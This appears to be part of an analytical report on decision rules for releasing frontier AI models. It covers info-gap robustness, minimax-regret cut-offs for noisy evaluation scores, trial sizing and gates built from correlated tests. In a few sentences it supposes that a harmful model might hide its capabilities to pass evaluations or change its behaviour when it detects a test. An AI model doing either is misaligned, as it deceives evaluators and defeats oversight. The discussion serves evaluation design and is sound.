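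The proposal is mainly about coordinating a response after prevention has failed, whereas a release threshold is part of prevention. It contains no simulation and doesn't test a numerical threshold. Its closest connection to thresholds is a warning about badly calibrated triggers. False alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. The registry could also supply scenarios for a threshold analysis, but someone would still have to build the model and estimate the losses. Mengesha acknowledges that the library could be too narrow or too broad, that companies could file plans they don't intend to carry out, and that regulated companies or officials could sway the choice of scenarios to benefit themselves.

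### What the ceiling decides

Ceilings of 15, 20 and 40 lead to three different thresholds for the same losses, so anyone who can choose the ceiling after seeing the table can choose the threshold.

A ceiling is also closely related to a range of probabilities. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) compares several methods for decisions under severe uncertainty and proves that, under mild conditions, an info-gap choice also minimizes the worst average loss over a set of probabilities. In the running table, a ceiling of 20 leads to the same choice as guarding against every *h* up to 0.185, and a ceiling of 15 to the same choice as guarding against every *h* up to 0.12. A committee that sets a ceiling to avoid arguing about probabilities is therefore still choosing, in effect, which probabilities to guard against.

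This relationship is at the centre of a long dispute about whether info-gap theory is new. Ben-Haim says it differs from worst-case methods because the analyst can choose a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich quotes this passage and answers that a formal proof connects info-gap robustness to Wald's maximin. The mathematical connection matters less to a regulator than whether it is easier to decide which scenarios are possible, as minimax loss requires, or how much loss is tolerable, as info-gap theory requires. A regulator with a legal limit on harm may well find the second judgement easier, but no such limit exists for most risks from frontier AI.

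The ceiling also ignores how far a loss falls below or above it. At *h* = 0.05, the middle threshold's expected loss is 5.25 units higher than the permissive one's, yet both are acceptable under a ceiling of 20. A developer who chooses the middle threshold for its robustness accepts that extra loss at the best estimate to tolerate a probability only 0.015 higher. Above the ceiling, a threshold that loses 21 and one that loses 1,000 both count as failures. This second defect is serious for catastrophic risks, where the size of a failure matters at least as much as whether it occurs.

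Supporters can reply that nobody has to rely on a single ceiling. Ben-Haim recommends plotting robustness against the required outcome, so that decision-makers can see how much robustness they lose by demanding a better outcome. In the running table, people who disagree about the ceiling can still agree on the permissive threshold if all their ceilings are between 3 and 18.5, or on the middle one if all are between 18.5 and 40. A regulator could also add a much higher ceiling that no option may exceed in any credible scenario. These suggestions help, but committee members who favour ceilings of 15 and 20 will still disagree about the threshold, because their ceilings fall in different ranges.

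### Searching around a poor estimate

Sniedovich's main criticism is that an info-gap analyst starts from an estimate and works outwards. If uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be badly wrong, and an option that does well near it may do poorly under the true values. He argues that the method suits small errors in a good estimate and so is unsuitable for the severe uncertainty it is meant to address. He posted *Review 2-2022* (2022), a review of a later chapter by Ben-Haim, under the heading "The rise and rise of voodoo decision making".

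With only the three original thresholds, the criticism makes no difference. Their expected losses never fall as *h* rises, so each threshold has a single upper limit, and a different estimate doesn't change which limit is higher. (If the estimate is itself above both limits, neither threshold is acceptable to begin with.)

The result changes if the decision-maker can also withhold the model and fund defences, at the earlier losses of 70, 70 and 5. This option has an expected loss of 70 − 65*h*, so with a ceiling of 35 it is acceptable only when *h* is above about 0.54, while the middle threshold is acceptable up to 0.485. For an analyst who starts from an estimate of 0.05, the middle threshold is the most robust option and the defence option is already unacceptable at that estimate. At an estimate of 0.60, only the defence option is acceptable. If the first analyst is wrong and *h* is actually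 0.60, the middle threshold has an expected loss of 40.75, compared with 31 for the defence option.

Ben-Haim's defenders answer that the estimate is the best information anyone has, and that it is useful to know how far it can be wrong before a decision becomes unacceptable. This reply works when the evidence makes the estimate more credible than distant values. A cyber evaluation that the developer has checked on models with known faults may meet that standard. A guess about the probability of a new kind of catastrophe often won't. In that case, the analyst should repeat the calculation from several quite different estimates. If the recommendation changes, as it does here, the robustness figure from any single estimate gives little reason for confidence.

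### Counting scenarios

Robust Decision Making avoids this difficulty because analysts can cover the whole range of futures. But if they then choose the option that passes in the most futures, they give every future the same weight. With the same four options, a ceiling of 35, and *h* running from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, the middle threshold passes in four of the eight cases, the permissive threshold and the defence option in three each, and the strict threshold in none. If an analyst adds 0.65 and 0.75 to study the dangerous end more closely, the defence option passes in five cases and the middle threshold still passes in four, so the defence option now ranks first even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the hazard.

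In the table of 20 futures, the middle threshold passes wherever the permissive one does and also in two other futures, so no weighting of those 20 could make the permissive threshold more robust. Adding a future in which *h* is 0.30 and the damage is 50 would break this pattern, because the permissive threshold would pass there with an expected loss of 18 and the middle one would fail with 20.75.

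A more general reply is that analysts needn't count at all. They can describe the conditions under which each option fails and let decision-makers judge how likely those conditions are. Decision-makers then need probabilities only at the end of the analysis, and only to judge whether they lie above or below a limit. With damage of 100 and a ceiling of 20, the permissive threshold fails when *h* exceeds 0.17 and the middle one when it exceeds 0.185. Current evidence about frontier AI could hardly distinguish those two probabilities, so a developer choosing between the two thresholds would do better to compare their losses on either side of the limits.

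## Choosing a cut-off when evaluation scores are noisy

The running table uses assumed error rates for each threshold. A developer who releases a model whenever its evaluation score is high enough sets those rates by choosing the cut-off. Because scores are noisy, any cut-off will put some models on the wrong side. The developer therefore has to choose a rule for turning a score into a decision before seeing the score.

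Wald judged such a rule by its average loss over the data that each possible state might produce, as Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) explain in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*. The middle row of the running table already uses this kind of average. Minimax regret averages regret instead of loss.

Let θ be the true net benefit of releasing a model, compared with holding it. If θ is positive, a false hold loses θ. If θ is negative, a false release loses the same amount as the size of θ. The regret of a rule at a given θ is

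probability of the wrong decision × loss from that decision,

and minimax regret compares rules by the largest value of this product over every θ that might be true.

In the running table, releasing a model instead of holding it gains 40 if the hazard is low, gains 20 if it is moderate and loses 60 if it is high. Suppose, for illustration, that a score measures this net benefit with a standard error of 40 and the developer releases every model with a positive score. The developer then holds back 16 per cent of low-hazard models and 31 per cent of moderate-hazard ones, and releases 7 per cent of high-hazard ones. The expected regrets are 6.3, 6.2 and 4.0 respectively. Without a score, a developer choosing between releasing every model and holding every model would hold them all, with a largest regret of 40. The test is therefore worth having even though its standard error is as large as the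 gain from releasing a low-hazard model.

Under minimax loss, the release decision would not depend on such a test, just as it did not depend on the gate earlier. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that maximin rules for treatment choice keep the status quo regardless of the data. Here, the status quo is not releasing the model.

### The cut-off for a normally distributed score

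Suppose the score is normally distributed around θ with a known standard error *s*, and the developer releases the model if the score exceeds *c*. Suppose also that losses from false release count *K* times. If Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, the two regrets are

false release (θ < 0): *K* |θ| Φ((θ − *c*)/*s*)

false hold (θ > 0): θ Φ((*c* − θ)/*s*).

Both regrets are largest when θ is a moderate distance from zero. A slightly harmful model often passes but does little damage, and a very harmful one hardly ever passes. With *K* = 1 and a cut-off of zero, both regrets reach their maximum of 0.17*s* when θ is about 0.75*s* away from zero, where the rule makes the wrong decision 23 per cent of the time.

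Raising *c* lowers the largest regret from false release and increases the largest regret from false hold, so the larger of the two is smallest at the cut-off where they are equal. The next table gives illustrative values of this cut-off for several weights. The last column shows how often a model with no net benefit would pass.

| Weight *K* on false release | Cut-off *c* | Largest regret | Pass rate at θ = 0 |
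|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17*s* | 50% |
| 3 | 0.41*s* | 0.28*s* | 34% |
| 10 | 0.85*s* | 0.44*s* | 20% |
| 100 | 1.64*s* | 0.83*s* | 5% |
| 970 | 2.33*s* | 1.26*s* | 1% |

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, solved this problem exactly for normal, yes-or-no and bounded outcomes. The table agrees with the results for normal outcomes that Tetenov (2014) quotes from that work in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*. In those results, a weight of 3 corresponds to a test at the 34 per cent significance level, 102 to the 5 per cent level and 970 to the 1 per cent level.

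The weight *K* is easily confused with the loss ratio. If the score measures net benefit in the same units as the running table, a highly hazardous model has a θ of −60 and a harmless one has a θ of 40, so the score already includes the ratio of 1.5. A developer who also set *K* to 1.5 would count the difference twice. A larger *K* makes sense if the score leaves out part of the harm, or if the decision-maker thinks causing harm is worse than withholding an equal benefit.

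For AI, the weakest assumption is that a sufficiently harmful model almost never passes. Under a normal distribution, a model ten standard errors below the cut-off has practically no chance of passing. But suppose one harmful model in a thousand hides its capabilities well enough to pass, however dangerous it is. If releasing such a model would cause a loss of 1,000*s*, the regret from concealment alone is *s*, about six times the largest regret in the first row. Raising the cut-off doesn't reduce this regret because these models would still pass, so the developer has to make concealment less likely or limit the damage after release.

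A cut-off also treats a score just above it very differently from one just below. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) addresses this, and a related complaint that average regret is too sensitive to chance variation in the sample, by proposing to minimize the average of squared regret. This penalizes large mistakes more heavily and leads to fractional treatment, in which only part of the population is treated. If the possible gain and loss from releasing a model are equal, the share of users who get it should equal the probability that it is acceptable. At a probability of 70 per cent, 70 per cent of users would get the model, whereas minimizing average regret would mean releasing it to everyone. If the loss is ten times the gain, only about half of users would get the model even at a probability of 99 per cent. As with the earlier argument for splitting users, this assumes that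 harm is proportional to the number of people with access.

### What a 5 per cent test implies

The usual 5 per cent test approves a new treatment only if its estimated benefit exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Tetenov calculates that someone who chooses this test to minimize the largest regret must consider a unit of harm from false approval 102 times as bad as a unit of benefit lost through false rejection.

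Textbooks often give a weight of 19 instead. That figure comes from a loss function that penalizes every false approval by 19 points and every false rejection by one, whatever the size of the mistake. Expected loss is then highest for treatments almost exactly as good as the old one. The test approves 5 per cent of those that are slightly worse and rejects 95 per cent of those that are slightly better, so a weight of 19 makes the two expected losses equal (19 × 5 = 95). Under regret, these mistakes count for little because the treatments are nearly equal, so it takes a much larger weight to justify the same test.

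Armstrong and colleagues reject the claim that hypothesis testing has no basis in decision theory. Wald's theory gives a test's error rates when every error of the same kind causes the same loss. They leave open whether that loss function is satisfactory. For AI, it has the defect described earlier of counting a minor harm as much as a catastrophe.

Tetenov thinks 102 is far more than ordinary loss aversion can explain. A regulator of frontier AI might still defend a weight of that size, but should then say so and apply it to the right kind of error. Evaluators often start by assuming that a model adds no risk and look for significant evidence that it does. If a developer releases the model whenever evaluators find no such evidence, the cut-off moves to −1.645*s*. By symmetry, that rule minimizes the largest regret for someone who gives false holds 102 times the weight of false releases.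 In the biology trial described earlier, novices with language models were an estimated 1.42 times as successful as those without, but the interval included the possibility of no effect. The rule would have allowed release on that result, although the best estimate was that the models helped.

Strict tests may also deter companies from submitting products they know are bad. Such a company might otherwise pay for a trial in the hope of a lucky result. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) shows that this gamble loses money on average if the regulator keeps the chance of passing a bad product below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. In the paper, the average late-stage drug trial costs $119 million and approval is worth $802 million, which gives a limit of 14.9 per cent. For a drug with sales in the top tenth, the limit falls to 2.7 per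 cent.

To take invented figures, if an AI evaluation cost $10 million and a launch was worth $1 billion, the same reasoning would give a level of 1 per cent. The argument also assumes that the company pays the full cost of each attempt. If a developer can cheaply rerun an evaluation in private and submit the best result, the regulator would have to set a much stricter level or control how often the developer runs the test.

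### Choosing the number of trials

Medical researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give a test at the 5 per cent significance level an 80 or 90 per cent chance (its power) of detecting an effect of a specified size. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, propose choosing a sample large enough to limit the largest regret instead. The planner sets a tolerance ε and collects enough data for a treatment rule whose expected result is within ε of the best treatment's in every possible state.

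Checking a trial's power at a single effect size can be misleading, because the regret from missed benefits may be larger at a smaller effect. If a 5 per cent test has 80 per cent power at an effect of size δ, its standard error is about 0.40δ. The test misses an effect of δ 20 per cent of the time, giving a regret of 0.20δ. The regret rises to 0.34δ for an effect of 0.59δ, which the test misses 57 per cent of the time.

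With equal weights on the two errors, it is better to adopt whichever treatment did better in the trial, even by a small margin. Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, reports that the largest regret of a 5 per cent test is about five times that of this simpler rule. The normal calculation gives the same ratio, 0.84*s* to 0.17*s*. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, the test needs about 25 times as many participants to match the simpler rule's largest regret.

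The more weight a regulator gives to false release, the more evaluation runs are needed to keep regret within a given limit. Suppose that a single run measures net benefit with a standard deviation of 50, in the running table's units, and that the regulator tolerates a maximum regret of 2. With the best cut-off for each weight, the developer needs 19 runs for *K* = 1, about 120 for *K* = 10 and about 430 for *K* = 100. These figures hold only if errors are independent across runs. Averaging over correlated runs, or over correlated versions of a model, reduces the noise by less.

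Tetenov also gives a bound for comparing two treatments when outcomes are bounded but the planner knows nothing else about them. If *M* is the difference between the best and worst possible outcome, it is sufficient to have

*n* ≥ (*M*/ε)² / (2*e*)

people in each group, where *e* is about 2.718. For an outcome that is simply success or failure and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this gives 74 people per group. The biology trial had 77 and 76, so by this standard it was large enough, even though the comparison of completion rates on its core tasks was uninformative.

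However, only about 6 per cent of participants completed those tasks. An error of 5 percentage points would be almost as large as the success rate, and a regulator worried about epidemics probably wouldn't consider it small. A tolerance of 1 point would require 1,840 people per group, which would bring the total for both groups to about $46 million at the trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant. The regulator has to decide how much harm a percentage point of novice success represents before it can judge whether the larger trial is worth the money.

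The same approach can help divide a testing budget between groups of people. To minimize Tetenov's bound on regret for the whole population, the planner sets sample sizes in proportion to group size to the power of two-thirds. A group eight times as large as another gets only four times the sample, so smaller groups get more than their proportional share.

The planner still has to choose ε. Tetenov notes a suspicion that researchers often choose the equivalent figure in power calculations to justify a sample size they have already settled on for other reasons. A Bayesian would avoid ε by designing the trial to maximize expected benefit. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, find that approach compelling when there is a credible prior, but say that Bayesians have struggled to explain how to specify one. For a new kind of AI hazard, regulators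 may find it easier to agree on a tolerable regret than on a prior.

### When the score predicts harm badly

More testing reduces noise but doesn't correct systematic error in the score. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) studies this problem in medicine. A doctor must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively, without knowing whether the patient is ill. Watching has a value of 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if ill. Aggressive treatment removes any disease but has side effects, so its value is *U* in both cases. The doctor should treat if the probability of illness exceeds 1 − *U*.

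Releasing a model corresponds to watching the patient, and holding it to treatment. In the running table, holding loses 40 whatever the hazard. If losses are rescaled so that a loss of 0 has a value of 1 and a loss of 100 has a value of 0, *U* is 0.6. The developer should then hold when the probability of high hazard exceeds 0.4, the same threshold that the odds rule gave for those two scenarios.

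Doctors estimate the probability of illness from data and act as if the estimate were right. Dominitz and Manski ask how large the regret can be when the prediction model is wrong. They divide patients into four equal-sized groups by a covariate, an observed characteristic with values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The probability of illness in each group can take 21 values from 0 to 1, which gives 194,481 possible states. They run the analysis once with all of these states and once with only those in which the probability never falls as the covariate rises.

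The paper compares five prediction models. One estimates each group's probability separately and is correct. The other four are a single average for all patients, a straight line, a logit curve (an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1), and a classifier that predicts only "ill" or "healthy" and is fitted to minimize mistakes. For each model that gives a probability, it tries nine cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 in each group, giving 6,561 combinations.

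The next table shows the largest regrets with unlimited data when *U* is 0.5 in every group. A cut-off of 0.5 would then be right for a correct model. "Best" means the best combination of cut-offs, where each group may have a different cut-off. Without data, the largest regret is 0.50.

| Prediction model | No restriction, cut-off 0.5 | No restriction, best | Never falling, cut-off 0.5 | Never falling, best |
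|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Logit curve | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ill-or-healthy classifier | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The single average is the clearest example of how the "right" cut-off can fail. When we know that the probability of illness never decreases from group 0 to group 3, the average tends to overstate the risk in group 0 and understate it in group 3. Cut-offs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for groups 0 to 3 compensate for this, reducing the largest regret from 0.25 to 0.08 with the same prediction. Even a correct model can do badly with a poor cut-off. Its largest regret at a cut-off of 0.9 is 0.40, which is not much better than having no data.

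The classifier does best among the wrong models in this table, but its advantage depends on the two errors being equally serious. When *U* is 0.2 in every group, the classifier's largest regret is 0.30, twice that of the single average or the logit curve with a suitable common cut-off. Since the classifier outputs only a classification, the doctor can't adjust the cut-off to suit the losses.

Dominitz and Manski also let *U* vary between the groups, from 0.1 to 0.9. A planner with no data can then keep the largest regret to 0.20. With a single cut-off for all groups, the largest regret is 0.28 even with the correct model and 0.31 to 0.44 with the wrong ones, so the planner would do better to ignore the predictions. With a separate cut-off of 1 − *U* for each group, the correct model's regret falls to zero. The single average and the straight line still do no better than having no data, and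 the logit curve does slightly worse, at 0.23.

The results are similar with a sample of only 40 patients, ten from each group. When *U* is 0.5, the correct model with a cut-off of 0.5 has a largest regret of 0.04. Some of the poor rules improve, and the straight line's regret at that cut-off falls from 0.34 to 0.25. With unlimited data, a bad rule may make the wrong choice for a group every time, but noise in a small sample sometimes pushes the estimate to the correct side of the cut-off. This is no reason to prefer small samples, since choosing a better rule helps much more.

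### From patients to AI models

AI evaluations can be wrong about real harm in the same systematic way. In the two biology studies described earlier, language models appeared to help novices much more with computer-based problems than with laboratory work. If a developer sets a cut-off as if the computer-based problems measured laboratory skill, adding more of those problems won't correct the mistake. The developer would do better to list the relationships between score and harm it considers possible, and compare cut-offs by their largest regret over that list.

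Knowing the general shape of the relationship could help a lot. In the medical example, knowing that the risk never falls reduces the straight line's regret from 0.34 to 0.08. A more capable model may also have better safeguards, so developers should check the equivalent assumption, that harm never falls as a model's capability score rises, before relying on it.

The medical results also give a reason to set separate cut-offs for biology, cybersecurity and manipulation, since the losses from the two errors probably differ between these areas. Some areas may have no relevant test at all. Dominitz and Manski find that when a model's predictions are uninformative about a group, the planner should decide for that group as if there were no data. If the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 1 and *U* is 0.6, the planner should hold. If the planner knows a narrower range, it should compare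 the midpoint with the cut-off. For a probability between 0.05 and 0.60, the midpoint is 0.325, which is below the cut-off of 0.4, so a planner limited to releasing or holding should release.

The regrets in the medical tables are not estimates for AI. The doctor has a random sample of patients from the population to be treated and knows which of them were ill. AI developers have released few frontier models and can't observe what a withheld model would have done. Dominitz and Manski also average welfare over many patients, so a mistake about one group affects only part of the total, whereas a single false release might cause a catastrophe. A model may also change its behaviour when it detects a test, which a tumour doesn't do.

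### Computing a rule without a formula

The normal case has a formula because one number describes the hazard and another describes the rule. With several scores and many possible relationships between scores and harm, finding the largest regret requires a computer search. Dominitz and Manski's grid requires nearly 1.3 billion regret calculations for each prediction model, and more groups or a finer grid would soon make this approach impractical.

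*Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding a rule that is good enough instead. A rule is *ε-minimax* if its worst expected loss is within ε of the lowest any rule can achieve. (In the sample-size calculation, ε limited the regret itself.) The method works on a fixed list of candidate rules and lets the decision-maker choose among them at random. It can minimize regret as well as loss.

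The algorithm starts by giving every candidate the same probability. In each round, it finds the state in which the current mixture does worst, then reduces each candidate's weight according to how badly it does there. After enough rounds, it averages the mixtures. If no candidate's loss can exceed *M* and there are *I* candidates, 2*M*² ln(*I*)/ε² rounds, rounded up, are enough for a tolerance of ε. For 100 cut-offs with losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, that is 3,685 rounds. Doubling the number of cut-offs adds only about 550 rounds, but tightening the tolerance to 0.01 requires 25 times as many.

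For the running table, the algorithm starts by giving each threshold a one-third chance. The average regrets in the three scenarios are 16.7, 10 and 26.7, so high hazard is the worst. The permissive threshold loses the most weight because its regret in that scenario is 60, while the strict one has no regret and keeps its weight. Over many rounds, the average approaches a four-fifths chance of the middle threshold and a one-fifth chance of the strict one, with a largest regret of 16. The earlier example of making a fifth of the users wait has the same proportions. A developer who won't choose a threshold by lottery and can't divide access between users has to use the middle threshold, which has a largest regret of 20.

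*Fictitious play* is an older method that economists have recently applied to minimax regret. The computer simulates a game between the decision-maker and an opponent who chooses the state. In each round, both sides choose the best reply to the average of the other's past choices. The minimax regret lies between the smallest regret that any rule could achieve against the opponent's average and the largest regret of the decision-maker's average rule, so the analyst can use the gap between these two numbers to see how close the search is to a solution.

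Both methods depend on finding the worst state in each round, which can be hard. Some researchers use neural networks for both sides of the game, but Aradillas Fernández and colleagues warn that such a search can settle on a solution that is best only among nearby alternatives. When applied to a release rule, the search could miss the worst state and report a maximum regret that is too low. Before accepting the figure, a regulator should ask other people to look for a worse state.

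## Correlated tests within one release review

The gate that requires 16 passes out of 20 did well in the earlier comparisons partly because its tests erred independently, but real tests often err together. If one test misses a hazardous model's flaw, others written in the same style will probably miss it too, and an acceptable model that fails one badly designed test may fail similar ones. For example, if the hidden scores behind the 20 tests have a correlation of 0.3 among models of the same class, the gate releases about 27 per cent of hazardous models instead of 5, and holds back about 14 per cent of acceptable ones instead of 4. With the losses in the running table, its largest regret rises from about 3 to about 16.

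*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how strict a gate must be when the tests' errors are correlated. The paper covers machine-learning models in general, and it calculates its results from assumed error rates rather than measurements of real tests.

### A gate with a shared source of error

In Pollanen's model, every candidate is either acceptable or unacceptable by one fixed requirement. The developer's gate requires *r* passes out of *k* tests. An unacceptable candidate passes any given test with probability *p*, the miss rate. An acceptable one fails any given test with probability η, the false-alarm rate.

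All the tests give imperfect evidence about the same requirement. If a model must be both hard to steal and unable to help build a pathogen, good results on one can't make up for failing the other. Pollanen would check such requirements separately and require every model to pass each check.

Behind each test result is a hidden score,

√ρ × *u* + √(1 − ρ) × *e*,

where *u* and *e* are standard normal variables. The model has a single *u* for the whole suite and a fresh *e* for each test. It passes a test if the score exceeds a cut-off, which Pollanen sets separately for each class to match *p* and η. For an unacceptable model, a high *u* means that its flaw hides well from the whole suite. For an acceptable one, it means that the tests easily recognise its quality. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two tests' hidden scores within one class, and in the basic model both classes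 have the same ρ.

Once *u* is fixed, the tests are independent and the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over *u* gives the probability *q* that an unacceptable model passes the gate and the probability σ that an acceptable one does.

### Precision and the most lenient gate

Pollanen judges a gate by its *deployment precision*, the probability that a model which has passed is acceptable. If the pool contains Ω unacceptable models for every acceptable one,

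precision = 1 / (1 + Ω*q*/σ).

For a precision of at least τ, the ratio *q*/σ must be at most (1 − τ)/(τΩ). If the target is 99 per cent and there are 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one, unacceptable models may pass at only about one ten-thousandth the rate of acceptable ones.

Pollanen proves that raising *r* always raises precision when both classes have the same latent correlation. A developer who cared only about precision would therefore require a pass on every test, even if that held back many acceptable models. Pollanen instead recommends the smallest *r* that meets the precision target. Raising *r* can only lower σ, so this gate passes more acceptable models than any stricter one. If no gate meets the target, the developer has to change the tests or openly accept a lower standard.

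His main example has a miss rate of 30 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and 1,000 unacceptable models to 10 acceptable ones. With 20 independent tests, the most lenient gate that reaches 99 per cent precision requires a model to pass at least 15. That gate has a precision of 99.6 per cent and passes almost every acceptable model.

But precision is an average over all the models the gate releases, and models that barely pass can be much worse than the average. In this example, about 62 per cent of the models that pass exactly 15 tests are unacceptable. These models hardly affect the precision because nearly all acceptable models pass more than 15. A developer who minimized expected loss at a loss ratio of 100 would require 17 passes, which still keeps 98 per cent of the acceptable models. The precision target is easier to explain to the public than a loss ratio, but here it allows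 releases that this developer would reject.

### What dependence costs

The more correlated the tests are, the stricter the gate has to be. With 20 tests and a latent correlation of 0.1, the developer has to require 19 passes and keeps 74 per cent of acceptable models. At 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes gives a precision of only 86 per cent. The 15-of-20 gate lets through about a thousand times as many unacceptable models at 0.3 as it does with independent tests, and its precision falls to 18 per cent.

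The developer can then add tests and require the model to pass them all. The next table gives Pollanen's figures for the number of tests needed and the share of acceptable models that pass.

| Latent correlation | Tests for 90% precision | Acceptable models kept | Tests for 99% precision | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 74% | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 66% | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 60% | 26 | 43% |
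| 0.3 | 25 | 51% | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 41% | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 32% | 5,182 | 9.7% |

The losses of acceptable models in the table come from the extra tests, not directly from correlation. If a model must pass all of a fixed suite of 20 tests, 56 per cent of acceptable models pass at a correlation of 0.3, compared with 36 per cent when the tests are independent, because the false alarms fall on fewer models. Pollanen proves that a pass-all suite can reach any precision below 100 per cent if it is large enough, but that the share of acceptable models it keeps then falls towards zero. With independent tests, a developer can avoid this by requiring models to pass a fixed fraction of the tests, set anywhere between the pass rates of unacceptable and acceptable models.

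The table also suggests that developers should look for tests that fail in different ways before they write more of the same kind. Cutting the latent correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the number of tests needed for 99 per cent precision from 74 to 13.

These figures assume that every test has the same error rates, every pair of tests has the same correlation, and the developer can always find another test with the same properties. A developer is unlikely to write 5,182 such tests for one hazard. Some kinds of dependence also help. Pollanen imagines two tests that always agree on acceptable models and always disagree on unacceptable ones. Each test might be worthless alone, but together they separate the two classes perfectly. He also warns against converting a correlated suite into an "effective number" of independent tests, because correlation changes the pass rates of the two classes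 by different amounts.

### Five hundred checkpoints and an unknown correlation

Pollanen applies the gate to a team's 500 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models from a series of training runs. Experience suggests that 10 of them are acceptable. The team has 12 tests with the same error rates as before and assumes a latent correlation of 0.2, but the true value might be 0.4.

| Gate | Acceptable kept at 0.2 | False releases at 0.2 | Acceptable kept at 0.4 | False releases at 0.4 |
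|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 94.8% | 7.2 | 92.8% | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 86.0% | 2.3 | 86.1% | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 62.1% | 0.4 | 69.4% | 4.3 |

No gate reaches 99 per cent precision. The strictest gate's precision is 94 per cent if the correlation is 0.2 but only 62 per cent if it is 0.4. That 32-point drop is about twice the 15 points the team would lose by relaxing the gate to 11 of 12 at the assumed correlation. To reach 99 per cent with a larger suite, the team would need 22 tests in total if the correlation is 0.2 and 216 if it is 0.4. Pollanen concludes that the team should measure the correlation before choosing between a stricter gate and a larger suite.

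If it can't, it can treat the two correlations as scenarios and compare the gates by regret. Let the loss be *L* times the expected number of false releases, plus the expected number of acceptable checkpoints lost. The next table illustrates this for *L* = 1. It is calculated from Pollanen's figures and doesn't appear in his paper. "No release" means rejecting all 500 checkpoints.

| Gate | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.4 | Regret at 0.2 | Regret at 0.4 | Largest regret |
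|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 7.7 | 26.4 | 4.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 11 of 12 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No release | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 6.3 |

A planner who trusts the correlation estimate of 0.2 chooses 11 of 12, while minimax regret selects 12 of 12. The stricter gate increases the loss by 0.5 if the estimate is right and reduces it by 6.8 if the correlation is 0.4. A planner who minimizes expected loss would also prefer the stricter gate if the probability of the higher correlation is above about 7 per cent.

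Minimax regret selects 11 of 12 at *L* = 0.2, switches to 12 of 12 at about *L* = 0.4, and switches to no release at about *L* = 2.8, which is still its choice at *L* = 10. Minimax loss switches to no release at a lower *L*, about 1.6.

These ratios look low for frontier AI because the pool contains 49 unacceptable models for every acceptable one. The ranking of the gates depends only on *L* multiplied by that number. For a single model that is equally likely to be acceptable or not, the same switching points are therefore loss ratios of about 19 and 135. At a loss ratio of 100, the developer of such a model would require it to pass all 12 tests.

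### Why the range needs an upper limit

The result also depends on 0.4 being the highest correlation considered. As the latent correlation approaches 1, the tests all return the same result and every gate behaves like a single test. In the checkpoint case, any gate would then release about 147 unacceptable checkpoints. If the team includes that scenario, minimax regret selects the no-release option even at *L* = 1.

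In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) study the extreme case in which a decision-maker knows how accurate each source is but nothing about how the sources are correlated. They show that with two possible states and two actions, the best guaranteed result comes from using the best source and ignoring the rest. In their example, half the patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment gains 30 for a Covid patient and loses 20 for a flu patient. Treating everyone with a cough guarantees an average gain of 8.5, while deciding by fever guarantees 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5, because the symptoms might be correlated in a way that makes the combination misleading.

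Switching from the worst-case criterion to regret doesn't help much. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (2023) shows that for many problems with equally good sources, following one chosen at random is optimal under both criteria. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) gives a similar result for two experts, where no rule has a lower worst-case regret than always following the first. A release team that assumes no limit on how its tests may be correlated would therefore get little or nothing from the other 11, so it needs some evidence about dependence to justify running more than one.

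### Robust design and a certificate from data

Pollanen proposes a version of his rule for teams that don't know the inputs exactly. The team first uses data to build a set of plausible values for the error rates, the pool's composition and the correlation in each class. The set should contain the true values with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. The team then finds each gate's lowest precision across the set and chooses the most lenient gate whose lowest precision meets the target. In the checkpoint case with correlations of 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest precisions are 40 per cent for the 11-of-12 gate and 62 per cent for the 12-of-12 gate, so a target of 60 per cent would require the stricter gate.

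Like satisficing robustness, this method ignores how far a gate exceeds or misses the target. A set built from guesses provides only a sensitivity analysis, not a guarantee. The team should also check every gate, because precision may fall as *r* rises if the two classes have different correlations.

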